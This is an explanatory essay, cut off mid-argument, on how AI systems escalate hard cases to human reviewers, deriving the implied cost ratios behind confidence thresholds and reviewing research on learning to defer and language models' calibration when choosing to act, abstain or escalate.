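# Does Escalating Hard Cases to Humans Hide Value Trade-offs?

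## How AI systems pass cases to people, and why this is said to hide value judgements

Escalation happens when an AI system passes a case to a person for a decision. Computer scientists usually call it deferral. Banks use it to screen card payments for fraud, hospitals to read medical images, and social networks to moderate posts. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) describes it as a form of triage, in which software handles the clear cases and human experts handle the ambiguous ones. Companies often present this as a way of keeping value judgements in human hands. When Meta (2026) announced a wider use of AI to enforce the rules on Facebook and Instagram, it wrote that AI "doesn't replace human judgment". Critics reply that somebody has already made much of the judgement by choosing which cases go to a person, and on what terms.

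An invented case illustrates those terms. A small social network bans threats. A program reads every reported post and estimates the probability that it is a threat. It removes the post if the estimate is at least 95 percent and leaves it up if the estimate is 5 percent or less. It escalates everything in between to a reviewer, which here means anyone who receives an escalated case. One evening a user writes "Friday. You'll regret it." under an acquaintance's photo. The program puts the chance of a threat at 60 percent and escalates the post. The reviewer sees the post and the score, but not the earlier messages, in which the two were planning a chilli-eating contest. The company allows 40 seconds per post. If no reviewer reaches the post within 24 hours, it stays up.

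The network's escalation policy sets when a case goes to a person, who receives it, the deadline, and what happens if nobody answers. These rules result in a value trade-off, which means accepting more of one harm or cost in order to have less of another. Here, they determine how many real threats the network tolerates to save one joke. Nobody at the company decided that number, but one could work it out by counting what stays up and what comes down.

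### The settings of an escalation policy

Every escalation policy has five settings, including the policies that nobody designed.

| Setting | In the invented case | What a change would exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Which cases | Posts on which the program is less than 95 percent sure | A cut-off of 90 percent saves reviewing and lets through more wrong automated decisions |
| Which reviewer | A contract moderator | A specialist in threats judges better, costs more and handles fewer posts |
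| What the reviewer sees | The post and the score | The whole conversation helps the reviewer and exposes more of the users' private messages |
| How long they have | 40 seconds | More time per post means fewer mistakes and a longer queue |
| The fallback | The post stays up after 24 hours | Automatic removal would take down more threats and more jokes |

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) give a similar list in *Humanwashing*, a polemic against loose talk of a "human in the loop". They ask who takes part, where these people sit in the process, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any real effect. Their list omits the fallback, which is what the system does when no reviewer answers in time. This omission matters because the fallback may settle a large share of the hard cases in a busy system.

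The 95 percent figure is a threshold, the level of confidence or risk at which the system switches between acting and escalating. The right threshold depends on how bad a mistake is. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) compares the human labour that an escalation uses with the damage done when the system acts and is wrong. The damage divided by the labour is the cost ratio. If a wrong decision is four times as bad as an escalation, the system should escalate whenever it is less than 75 percent sure. By the same arithmetic, the network's 95 percent threshold implies that a wrong decision is twenty times as bad as an escalation. Because the network uses the same threshold for removing posts and for leaving them up, it treats deleting a joke as no worse than leaving up a threat, and no better. The company may believe the two mistakes are equally bad, but more probably nobody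 considered the question.

The arithmetic also assumes that the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If the program is right only 80 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, it will act alone on many posts that the company meant a person to see. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an AI agent makes an implicit escalation decision each time it acts without asking, and they found that language models differ widely in how sure they must be before they act. A company that sets no threshold and installs a model without checking this therefore adopts whatever threshold the model already has.

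The system also has a capacity, the number of escalated cases that reviewers can handle in a given time. Suppose 4,000 posts a day fall short of the network's threshold and the reviewers can manage 3,000. The remaining thousand go to the fallback and stay up, whatever they contain. The company could hire more reviewers, lower the threshold, or cut the review time per post from 40 seconds to 30, which would just cover the shortfall. Each remedy burdens different people. In Wang and Rachev's mathematical model, the policy with the lowest total cost changes with the length of the queue. As the backlog grows, the system keeps its reviewers for the riskier cases and itself decides others that it would have escalated on a quiet day. Two identical posts may then be treated differently at noon and at midnight. To make the calculation possible, the model converts every harm, including delay, into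 expected monetary loss, which is itself a value judgement.

Published policies tend to be much shorter than the invented one. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, has a governing rule of two clauses: the system may queue a case for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. The paper's reason is that some mistakes lead to a wasted trip while others deprive a person of aid, and automation should advance slowly where the second kind is possible. This is an explicit value trade-off that accepts slower and more laborious decisions in return for fewer wrongful refusals by a machine. But the rule covers only the first of the five settings. If no reviewer reaches an applicant's case, the applicant gets no aid, and the rule permits this because the system has not rejected them.

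### Handing over a case and asking for approval

"Human in the loop" covers at least two different jobs. In a full handover, the reviewer receives the post and decides whether to remove it, leave it, warn the writer, or ask for the rest of the conversation. In an approval, the program proposes an action, such as removal, and the reviewer answers yes or no. Both are escalation because the case waits for a person's decision.

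Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, define the difference precisely by borrowing from the theory of computation and modelling the AI system as a machine that can pause to query a human. A query is "real" only if the answer can lead the machine to more than one possible output, and an emergency stop does not count as an output. When none of the queries is real, the person can only let the machine finish or halt it, which the paper calls trivial monitoring. When the machine makes one real query and adopts the answer as its result, the person has completed the work. In a richer form, machine and person pass the work back and forth with no limit fixed beforehand. In the paper's example, a route planner might offer a single route to accept or reject, offer several routes to choose from, or request the driver's reason for travelling and end by suggesting the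 train.

On this definition, a yes-or-no button is trivial monitoring. The term slightly understates the approver's power, since a last gatekeeper can prevent serious harm, as Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, and vetoing a removal affects the person the post targeted. But the approver cannot propose a different trade-off. An approver who thinks the right response to "Friday. You'll regret it" is to quietly ask the recipient about it can't choose that option. A handover allows it, provided the reviewer has the time and information to think of it.

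### The charge and the defence

Critics argue that an organisation which escalates its hard cases has already chosen how much harm to accept and who will bear it. In their view, calling the outcome human judgement conceals that choice and leaves the blame with a reviewer who had 40 seconds to decide and saw only half the conversation.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) argues that threshold choices "encode value judgments" about which harms matter, and that harms that are easy to count get attention ahead of those that are diffuse or slow to build up. The paper is about reporting AI incidents to authorities, but its argument also applies to passing cases to people. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) disputes the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues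 use the word "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for talk of human involvement that makes a system look good without disclosing its possible downsides. They also see a legal temptation to add a nominal reviewer, because some European data rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and such a reviewer can put a decision outside them.

The suspicion that delegation hides value judgements is older than AI. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) describes how people and institutions avoid making decisions or make them easier. Writing a rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and little when a case arrives. Delegating can take the delegator little thought in advance, at least on the substance, and shifts the burden to the delegate. The paper's central example is a legislature that cannot agree on values, or fears the voters, and so enacts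 a vague standard such as "the public interest" and lets an agency fill it in. The legislators can then be confident that the agency will take the blame. The comparison is, if anything, too kind to a social network that passes hard cases to contract moderators, who lack a regulatory agency's staff, time and power to make rules.

Defenders of escalation argue that whoever writes a rule cannot foresee every case, so the rule will catch some posts wrongly and miss others, whereas a reviewer can see the actual post. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit accept this, and hold that delegation is the better choice when the delegator cannot produce a workable rule and a trustworthy delegate would do better on the merits. On this view, an organisation that sends unclear cases to a competent person hides nothing, because it gives the judgement to the person who has the information.

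A stronger version of the defence does not depend on people being more accurate. *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, it is unjust for a machine to decide, even if human experts agree that the decision was right. Its reason is that respect for the person's dignity requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the outcome. Few doubtful posts put anyone's life or liberty at stake, though a report to the police might. The argument also requires reviewers to take responsibility for each decision, and a reviewer who clicks through 700 approvals in a shift does not do so in any sense that respects the people concerned. The defence therefore depends on what the reviewer actually does, as does the charge that escalation hides value judgements.

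### Who makes the trade-off

There are three possible answers to whether escalation hides value trade-offs, and they differ over who makes the trade-off in the end.

An accountable person may review the case. The reviewer reads the whole conversation, weighs the chance that one user is afraid against the chance that the other was joking, and decides. Either user can then ask why and get a reply from someone who could have decided otherwise. Defenders of escalation promise this kind of review, which requires time, information, the power to choose among real alternatives, and the reviewer's name on the decision.

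The trade-off may instead be made by the people who choose the threshold, the deadline and the fallback. One sign of this would be that replacing one competent reviewer with another changes very little, while lowering the threshold from 95 to 90 percent changes what happens to hundreds of posts a day. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) shows how easily this can be overlooked. Meta assures users that its Community Standards will stay the same and that only the enforcement will change, with people still making the final decision on, for instance, appeals against a disabled account. Yet enforcing the same written standards with a different threshold can leave different posts standing, and Meta's text does not specify the threshold, the deadline or the fallback.

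The remaining possibility is that nobody makes the trade-off. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit observe that delegates can also avoid a decision by adopting rules, passing the matter on again, or simply "picking", which means settling on an option without a reason. The network's reviewer may work from a sheet on which a weekday plus a bad outcome counts as a threat, or may approve whatever the program proposes. If whoever wrote the sheet carefully weighed threats against jokes, the trade-off is theirs and is part of the policy. If the sheet came from another company and the 95 percent was the software's default, the trade-off belongs to no one. *Don't blame me* (2026) cites the view that oversight built on pseudo-choices is neither effective nor morally responsible. It also reports that restricting an overseer's choices can improve safety and accuracy, so a company might get better results from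 reviewers who decide less.

One system can fit all three descriptions on the same day. For example, a senior moderator deliberates over whether to make a report to the police, the system settles most posts by applying the threshold, and a thousand unread posts stay up because of a default that no one remembers choosing.

### What counts as a stated trade-off

A trade-off is stated when it is written down with the reason for it and who is responsible for it, so that the people affected could dispute it. This standard resembles one that the philosopher Norman Daniels proposed for rationing health care among people who disagree about principles. In *Accountability for reasonableness*, Daniels (2000) asks for public reasons that fair-minded people would accept as relevant, and for a way to challenge and revise the decision. He does not ask for a complete set of principles in advance, since the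 reasons can develop as real cases come up. A trade-off can therefore be stated without reducing it to a number or a formula.

For any setting of an escalation policy, four questions bring out whether the trade-off is stated:

- What does it exchange for what?
- Who chose it?
- Is it written down?
- Can those affected dispute it?

The network's fallback rule leaves unread posts up after 24 hours, which protects harmless jokes and saves the wages of a night shift but keeps some threats visible. Suppose an engineer chose this rule in the week before launch because the removal function was not ready. The rule appears as one line in a configuration file, with no reason or name beside it. A user who reports a threat and hears nothing back cannot dispute the rule because they have no way to know it exists. To make it a stated trade-off, the company would have to publish the rule with its reason,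 name the manager who answers for it, and give people who report threats somewhere to object.

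## Reading the trade-off out of an escalation threshold

The network's 95 percent threshold, like its fallback rule, has no reason or name attached. Reading it as a cost ratio of 20 assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. How far to trust such a reading depends on its assumptions, so the derivation below goes one step at a time.

### The basic rule

Write p for the probability that the system's own decision is right, c_w for the cost of a wrong action and c_l for the cost of an escalation, which is mostly the reviewer's labour. Assume that a right action costs nothing and, for now, that the reviewer never makes a mistake. A system that acts will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating costs c_l whatever the right answer turns out to be. The system should therefore escalate when

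c_l < (1 − p) × c_w, which rearranges to p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so a company that values a wrong removal at $40 and a review at $10 gets the same 75 percent threshold as one that values them at $4 and $1. If t is the threshold and R is the cost ratio c_w/c_l, then t = 1 − 1/R, or equivalently R = 1/(1 − t).

A threshold of 75 percent implies a ratio of 4, and 90 percent implies 10. The ratio rises faster as the threshold approaches 100 percent. Moving the threshold from 50 to 60 percent raises the ratio from 2 to 2.5, while moving it from 95 to 99 percent raises it from 20 to 100. An engineer who goes from 95 to 99 percent "to be on the safe side" is weighting mistakes five times as heavily against the reviewers' time, probably without seeing it that way.

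Computer scientists know this as Chow's rule, after the pattern-recognition researcher C. K. Chow. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to a 1957 paper, and in 1970 Chow worked out how a system's error rate falls as it declines more cases. In this literature, a machine "rejects" a case when it declines to decide it. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), mentions that a human expert could take over the declined cases, but the rule itself includes only a fixed penalty for declining, not an expert. Whoever sets that penalty has to consider what happens to the cases the system declines.

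When there are only two possible decisions, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 50 percent, so a threshold of 50 percent or less never triggers an escalation. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) gives the equivalent condition that declining can be the better choice only if a mistake is more than twice as bad as declining.

The same threshold can be written with different numbers, depending on which outcome is scored as zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proposes that tests of language models state a confidence target t and score answers so that a model gains by answering only when its confidence exceeds t. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a target of 75 percent, the loss is 3. This matches the ratio of 4 above, because abstaining is 1 point worse than a right answer and a wrong answer is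 4 points worse. The paper mistakenly lists the penalty for 75 percent as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of 67 percent. A product team could make the same kind of error when setting an escalation threshold.

### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Reviewers make mistakes, especially when they have only 40 seconds and half the conversation. Suppose the reviewer is right with probability q. The expected cost of escalating is then the labour cost plus the expected cost of a wrong answer from the reviewer, c_l + (1 − q) × c_w, while the expected cost of acting is still (1 − p) × c_w. These are equal at the new threshold, t = q − c_l/c_w, so the implied cost ratio becomes R = 1/(q − t).

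| How often the reviewer is right | Ratio implied by a 75% threshold | Ratio implied by a 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 4 | 20 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 25 |
| 95% | 5 | None |
| 85% | 10 | None |
| 75% or less | None | None |

"None" means that no ratio, however large, would justify the threshold. If the program is 94 percent sure about a post and a reviewer is right 90 percent of the time, escalating the post means paying for a review and getting a decision that is less likely to be right. So if the network's reviewers are right on 95 percent of posts or fewer, its threshold cannot have come from weighing mistakes against labour. It might have another justification, such as the view that a person ought to answer for every doubtful removal. But then the company is accepting less accurate decisions for that reason, and no one can tell this from the threshold alone.

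Treating q as a single number is the weak point here. A reviewer who can open the whole conversation may do very well on the posts the program gets wrong, but badly on posts in unfamiliar slang. The formula should use the reviewer's accuracy on cases near the threshold, which may be far from the average over all cases.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same formula for a small language model that hands tasks to a larger, more expensive one. In its simulation, the larger model is right 90 percent of the time, a wrong final answer costs 1 and a handover costs 0.15. The threshold at the moment of answering is therefore 0.90 − 0.15, or 75 percent. A wrong answer actually costs about 6.7 times as much as a handover (1/0.15), but an observer who assumed the larger model was infallible would infer from the threshold that it costs only 4 times as much.

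Shaikh is mainly interested in when the small model should hand over. It can do so at any point while writing its answer, and each further token, or fragment of text, gives some evidence about whether the answer will be right. Since the penalty for another token is only 0.002 in the simulation, waiting is usually better. The best policy keeps its threshold between 2 and 8 percent for nearly the whole answer, then raises it to 75 percent at the last step, when no more evidence can arrive. The penalties stay the same throughout. Anyone who saw the model continue at 8 percent confidence and applied R = 1/(1 − t) would wrongly conclude that a mistake was barely worse than a handover. This makes the thresholds of AI agents, which work through long tasks step by step, much harder to interpret than those of a program that scores a post once.

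In the simulation, this policy got 96.0 percent of answers right while handing over 40 percent of the queries. Handing over every query got 90.1 percent right, but Shaikh warns against making much of the gap, which arises because the simulated larger model is as reliable on hard questions as on easy ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent as the share of failing answers that showed signs of success, which Shaikh calls "confidently wrong", rose from zero to 30 percent. Handovers also fell, from 47 to 37 percent, because the system kept cases it should have passed on. Shaikh proves a bound on the extra loss from such misjudgements and concludes that, in practice, better calibration helps more than a cleverer decision rule. A first trial with two real coding models confirmed two of the three predictions that Shaikh had registered beforehand.

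### Two kinds of mistake

The derivation so far assigns the same cost to every wrong action, so a missed threat counts as much as a wrongly deleted joke, and the cases to escalate form a band symmetrical around 50 percent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes as acting when the probability is below c or above 1 − c and declining in between, where c is the cost of declining divided by the cost of a mistake. The network's band from 5 to 95 percent is this rule with c = 0.05.

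Now suppose the two mistakes differ in severity, with a loss of 20 for a missed threat and 5 for a wrongful removal, and that an escalation has a loss of 1. Let h be the probability that the post is a threat. Leaving the post up has an average loss of 20 × h, and removing it has an average loss of 5 × (1 − h). If the reviewer is perfect, escalating has a loss of 1. Leaving the post up has the lowest average loss when 20 × h is below 1, that is, when h is below 5 percent. Removing it has the lowest when 5 × (1 − h) is below 1, that is, when h is above 80 percent. The system should escalate every post with h between 5 and 80 percent.

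Each edge of the band carries its own ratio. The lower edge gives 1/0.05, so a missed threat is 20 times as bad as an escalation, and the upper edge gives 1/(1 − 0.80), so a wrongful removal is 5 times as bad. Dividing one by the other yields the comparison that users would probably most like to argue about: this policy would delete up to four jokes to stop one threat. A single published "confidence threshold" would conceal it completely. (Doctors deciding whether to treat a patient use closely related arithmetic, under the name threshold probability.)

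Reviewer error moves the two edges by different amounts. Suppose reviewers miss 10 percent of real threats and delete 5 percent of jokes. Escalating a post then costs 1, plus 2 × h for the missed threats, plus 0.25 × (1 − h) for the deleted jokes. The lower edge rises from 5 to about 7 percent, but the upper edge drops from 80 to about 56 percent. "Friday. You'll regret it.", which the program scored at 60 percent, no longer goes to a person. On these costs the system should delete it, because the risk that a reviewer would miss a real threat is too high. An outsider who saw the new band and assumed perfect reviewers would infer that the company would delete between six and seven jokes to stop one threat, when the actual number was still four.

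### Training the predictor and the escalation rule together

The methods so far add a threshold to a finished predictor. In 2018 David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed learning to defer, which takes the person downstream into account during training. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, adopt the same framework but argue that the earlier method does not let the model adapt to the particular expert it works with. Their method simultaneously trains a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert gets the case.

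Training uses a score for the whole team, called the system loss. If the rejector keeps a case, the loss is a penalty that depends on the classifier's prediction and the true answer. If the rejector passes the case on, the loss is the penalty for consulting the expert, which may depend on the case, the true answer and what the expert said. Training searches for the classifier and rejector with the lowest average loss. Since that average is hard to minimise directly, Mozannar and Sontag substitute a smoother function and prove that minimising it leads to the same decisions.

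The value trade-off enters through those two amounts, which the designer has to supply. Setting the expert's cost to a constant gives Chow's rule. In the version that Mozannar and Sontag analyse most closely, a mistake by either the classifier or the expert costs 1, and the expert's time costs nothing. The best policy is then to pass a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. They note that it is easy to add a charge for each consultation, which turns this policy into the rule with q − c_l/c_w, except that q can now vary from case to case. With several experts, each would need its own such term.

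A company that used the simplest version unchanged would be treating a missed threat and a deleted joke as equally bad and its moderators' time as free, even if nobody there had set a threshold.

Joint training also changes which people the classifier serves well. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups, in which the expert classifies everyone in the larger group correctly. A simple classifier trained to fit everyone classifies neither group properly. If the classifier and the rejector are trained together, the classifier can concentrate on the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This reduces the total number of mistakes, but the classifier may be useless for the larger group, which matters if the expert's hours are cut. Another setting, α, controls how far the classifier neglects cases the expert gets right, and they suggest tuning it as an ordinary technical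 parameter. After joint training there may be no threshold to read, so an outsider who wants the cost ratio has to ask for the loss function.

### The thresholds that language models come with

Companies increasingly hand decisions to general-purpose language models, which come without a threshold or loss function that the buyer can inspect. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured what such models do when they can either act or escalate. They gave eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, yes-or-no tasks drawn from large records of human decisions. The models had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. An answer counted as correct if it matched what the people in the record had done. This makes the human always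 right by construction, so the simple rule applies without any adjustment for reviewer error.

In the first turn of each trial, the model read the case and made a prediction with a sentence of reasoning. In the second, it saw that prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. To separate caution from self-confidence, the researchers usually added a hint with a known accuracy, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. They varied the hint and plotted how often a model escalated at each level of accuracy. They then fitted a straight line and took the accuracy at which it crossed 50 percent escalation as the model's implicit threshold. The last column below gives R = 1/(1 − t), calculated from their figures.

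| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

The values above 100 percent come from extending the straight line past the end of the accuracy scale. These two models still escalated more than half of the time at high accuracies, so their lines cross 50 percent escalation only beyond 100 percent accuracy, and those values can't be sensibly converted into ratios. Several of the other curves were not straight either, and some did not fall steadily, so the ratios are rough. A low threshold means that a model acts readily. A remark in the paper's introduction links lower thresholds with a preference for escalating, but this contradicts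 the definitions and results in the rest of the paper.

The gaps are large, even if the estimates are rough. A firm that switched between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, two models from the same company and generation, to save money or gain accuracy would change the weight it implicitly gives to a mistake by a factor of five without changing its written policy. Model size did not predict caution, since the larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while the larger GPT-5 model was less cautious.

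The researchers then removed the hints. Comparing a model's escalation rate without a hint to its own curve gives the model's implicit estimate of its accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's self-estimate averaged 80 percent, close to its true accuracy of 78 percent, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low, on loans, to 27 points too high, on toxic comments. Overconfidence lowers the working threshold by the same amount. A system with a nominal threshold of 75 percent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 points acts whenever its real chance of being right exceeds 65 percent. A well-calibrated system would do the same if a mistake were only 2.9 times as bad as an escalation. Self-estimates also did not predict how cautious a model was. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97 percent, but was among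 the models most reluctant to act.

The researchers tested whether a company can simply tell the model what ratio it wants. They added a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, then counted how often each model made the choice that a 75 percent threshold would require.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
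| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The sentence had almost no effect on the Qwen model until the researchers also let the model reason at length. Even with the best combination, GPT-5-mini chose wrongly in about one case in eight. Fine-tuning worked far better. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1. The model then chose correctly almost every time, at ratios from 2 to 50 and on the film task, which it had not seen in training.

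That success depended on the hint. Without it, the fine-tuned model made up an accuracy figure, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and did the arithmetic correctly using that figure. At a cost ratio of 4, where the exact figure matters most, it was right in only 48 to 68 percent of cases. Training can make a model apply a stated cost ratio, but how often the model is right must still be measured separately, since most real deployments have no hint that provides this figure.

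An appendix repeats the experiment with moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people. The six models that took part (content filters blocked the two GPT-5 models) escalated between 68 and 100 percent of these cases, with or without a hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the models recognised that such questions have no objectively correct answer. They may be right, but low accuracy can explain most of the result. Even with the hint, the models matched the recorded human choice only 61 to 70 percent of the time, which is reason enough to escalate for every model with a threshold above 80 percent. The exception is Qwen3.5-9B, which had a threshold of 56 percent and an accuracy of 61 percent. It should have acted in most of the dilemmas, but it escalated 68 percent of them. This is some evidence that moral content by itself makes models more cautious, but it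 comes from one model. The framework also fits these cases badly, since a "probability of being correct" has little meaning if the options share no common scale.

### Stated costs and newer models

Most companies now have access to stronger models than these eight, but later experiments give little reason to think the problem has gone away. Nearly all of those experiments let a model abstain instead of passing the case to a person.

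Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that they would gain 1 point for a right answer, lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and score nothing for abstaining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99 percent sure. The models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, still answered nearly every question, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test on which they were often wrong. Their stated confidence was far from perfect, but when the researchers used it and the known penalty to decide when each model should answer, every model's score on that test improved.

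GPT-5-nano behaved very differently in the two experiments. When a person was available to take the case and a hint supplied the odds, it escalated unless its accuracy reached about 91 percent. When it could leave exam questions blank, it almost never did. A model's implicit threshold therefore depends on the set-up, and a company has to measure it in its own.

The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model abstains. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested small open models with an explicit threshold in the prompt. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Someone who saw only the 91 percent figure would have inferred a very cautious policy and a high cost ratio,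 although the models were mostly responding to the added line. Even when Moon told models the probability that their answer was correct, they barely responded to the threshold.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the other side in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They found that GPT-4o, an older model, abstained half of the time at a confidence of about 77 percent, with a gradual transition around that point. They also added patterns of activity associated with high or low confidence inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. Abstentions fell to 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards confidence and rose to 66.5 percent with the strongest push away from it. So a quantity that works like confidence does drive the choice, and thresholds in the instructions do shift it. But the researchers' first wording of those instructions had almost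 no effect on Gemma, and they had to try twenty paraphrases to find a reliable one. The 77 percent figure may also depend on the wording, because the prompt told GPT-4o that it was better to be safe than sorry.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 20 models on 15,000 questions, each with its own penalty for a wrong answer. It deducted 2 points for an unnecessary refusal because the user would have to seek help elsewhere. This deduction corresponds to the penalty for escalating a case. If a wrong answer loses 20 points, a model should answer when it is at least 86 percent sure, but with no penalty for refusing, the threshold would rise to 95 percent. Newer models were not reliably better at choosing when to answer. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61 percent for the older GPT-5. But it declined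 only 62 percent of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. In the four models where the researchers tried extended reasoning, it also led to more right answers and fewer appropriate refusals, with no consistent overall gain.

The severity scores in that benchmark also come mostly from language models. Lei and colleagues showed model judges four questions at a time, asked which would have the gravest and the mildest consequences if answered wrongly, and turned the replies into a scale. They checked it against human ratings of a sample. This is a reasonable way to score 15,000 questions, but it means that a ranking of how responsibly models weigh harms depends on how other models weigh them.

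Models can also err in the opposite direction. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) gave seven models a quiz in which they could consult an expert with a stated accuracy, a fee and a cost of waiting, so the rule with q − c_l/c_w applies. Models sought help even when it was certain to lower their score. They were more likely failing to weigh the costs as the rule requires than acting on an infinite cost ratio, which their behaviour would imply if taken at face value.

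*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents a training method meant to make a model adjust its answers to whatever target the user states, after an earlier attempt failed to produce different behaviour at different targets. Until such methods have been shown to work on real tasks, it seems safer to keep the threshold outside the model, in ordinary code, where someone can at least look it up. However, in Moon's results, an outside threshold tuned on one set of questions did worse than the simple abstention line when applied to another set.

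### What a threshold leaves open

Economists and computer scientists have studied how to infer people's preferences from their decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers yes-or-no decisions, where an observer tries to infer how someone weighs the two possible mistakes. Its running example is an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the doctor minimises expected harm, the observer can infer the trade-off from the probability of a heart attack at which the doctor switches from waiting to treating.

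They prove that doubtful cases make this possible. Every doctor treats an obvious heart attack, so an observer learns nothing about a doctor's values from obvious cases. The observer needs fewer cases overall when more of them fall near the switching point. Likewise, if the network's program scored every post below 2 percent or above 98 percent, thresholds of 90 and 97 percent would produce identical decisions, and an observer could never tell which one was in use.

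The method also requires the true probabilities and a decision-maker who uses them well. Laidlaw and Russell note that the trade-off generally can't be recovered from someone who decides badly, because a poor decision under one set of values can look just like a good decision under another. They can still recover it in some cases, for instance when the doctor ignores part of the evidence but makes the best use of the rest. Escalation systems seldom come with such guarantees. With a perfect reviewer and a system that overrates itself by 10 points, a nominal threshold of 75 percent implies a cost ratio of 2.9. If the system instead underrates itself by 5 points and the reviewer is right 85 percent of the time, the ratio is 20. Without measurements of the system's calibration and the reviewer's accuracy, the 75 percent threshold hardly narrows down the cost ratio.

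Even with both measurements, the calculation gives only the ratio that would make the threshold sensible, whether or not anyone had that ratio in mind. The same threshold gives a ratio of 20 whether a safety team chose it after arguing for a month, a supplier set it as the default, or a manager kept it because it produced as many cases as the reviewers could handle. Only the safety team could explain to a user why the ratio is 20 rather than 10.

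## Deciding which cases count as hard

A policy that escalates cases when the system's confidence falls below a threshold treats "hard" as meaning "uncertain". People also call a case hard when informed people disagree about it, when the stakes are high, or when the options are "on a par", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term for two options that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. A system can be very confident about such cases, and then it does not escalate them.

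### What a confidence score detects

The message "Friday. You'll regret it." is hard because the program lacks information. The earlier messages about the chilli contest would make its meaning clear, and without them 60 percent is a reasonable estimate. A confidence score measures this kind of difficulty if the program is well calibrated, but it fails even here when the program confidently misreads unfamiliar slang.

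Suppose a stranger writes "See you on Friday" under a photo of a mosque. Half of the Muslims who see the post read it as a threat and hardly anyone else does, although they all know the same facts. The program learned from the labels of earlier raters, few of them Muslim, and estimates a 4 percent chance that the post is a threat. This accurately predicts what most raters would say. Because the estimate is below the 5 percent cut-off, the post stays up and no reviewer learns that people disagree about it.

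Another post gives the time a named child walks home from school. The program estimates a 3 percent chance that the post is a threat, which may be exactly right, but a 3 percent chance of a threat to a child is alarming. If missing such a threat were 100 times as bad as escalating a post, a reviewer should see every post of this kind that scores above 1 percent. The network could set a separate threshold for posts about children, but somebody has to think of it, because the score measures only probability.

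Finally, a woman publishes a screenshot of a threat from her former partner, with his name, to warn others. The program correctly classifies the image as containing a threat, with 98 percent confidence, and removes the post. The hard question is whether the post should be removed. Leaving it up would warn other women and respect her wish to speak, while removing it would protect the man from an online mob and perhaps protect her from his revenge. A reviewer could know every relevant fact and still find neither option better. As the program gets better at recognising threats, it becomes less likely to send a post like this to a human reviewer.

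### The argument from parity

Most people assume that a choice is hard because they don't know enough. Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, answers with an example in which ignorance can hardly be the problem: which of two desserts tastes better to you right now. You try a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and judge that neither is tastier. They might be equally tasty, so you add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it. If the two had been equal, the improved pie would now have to win. Yet you may still judge that neither is tastier. This is the small-improvement test, and it works for any two options A and B:

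1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
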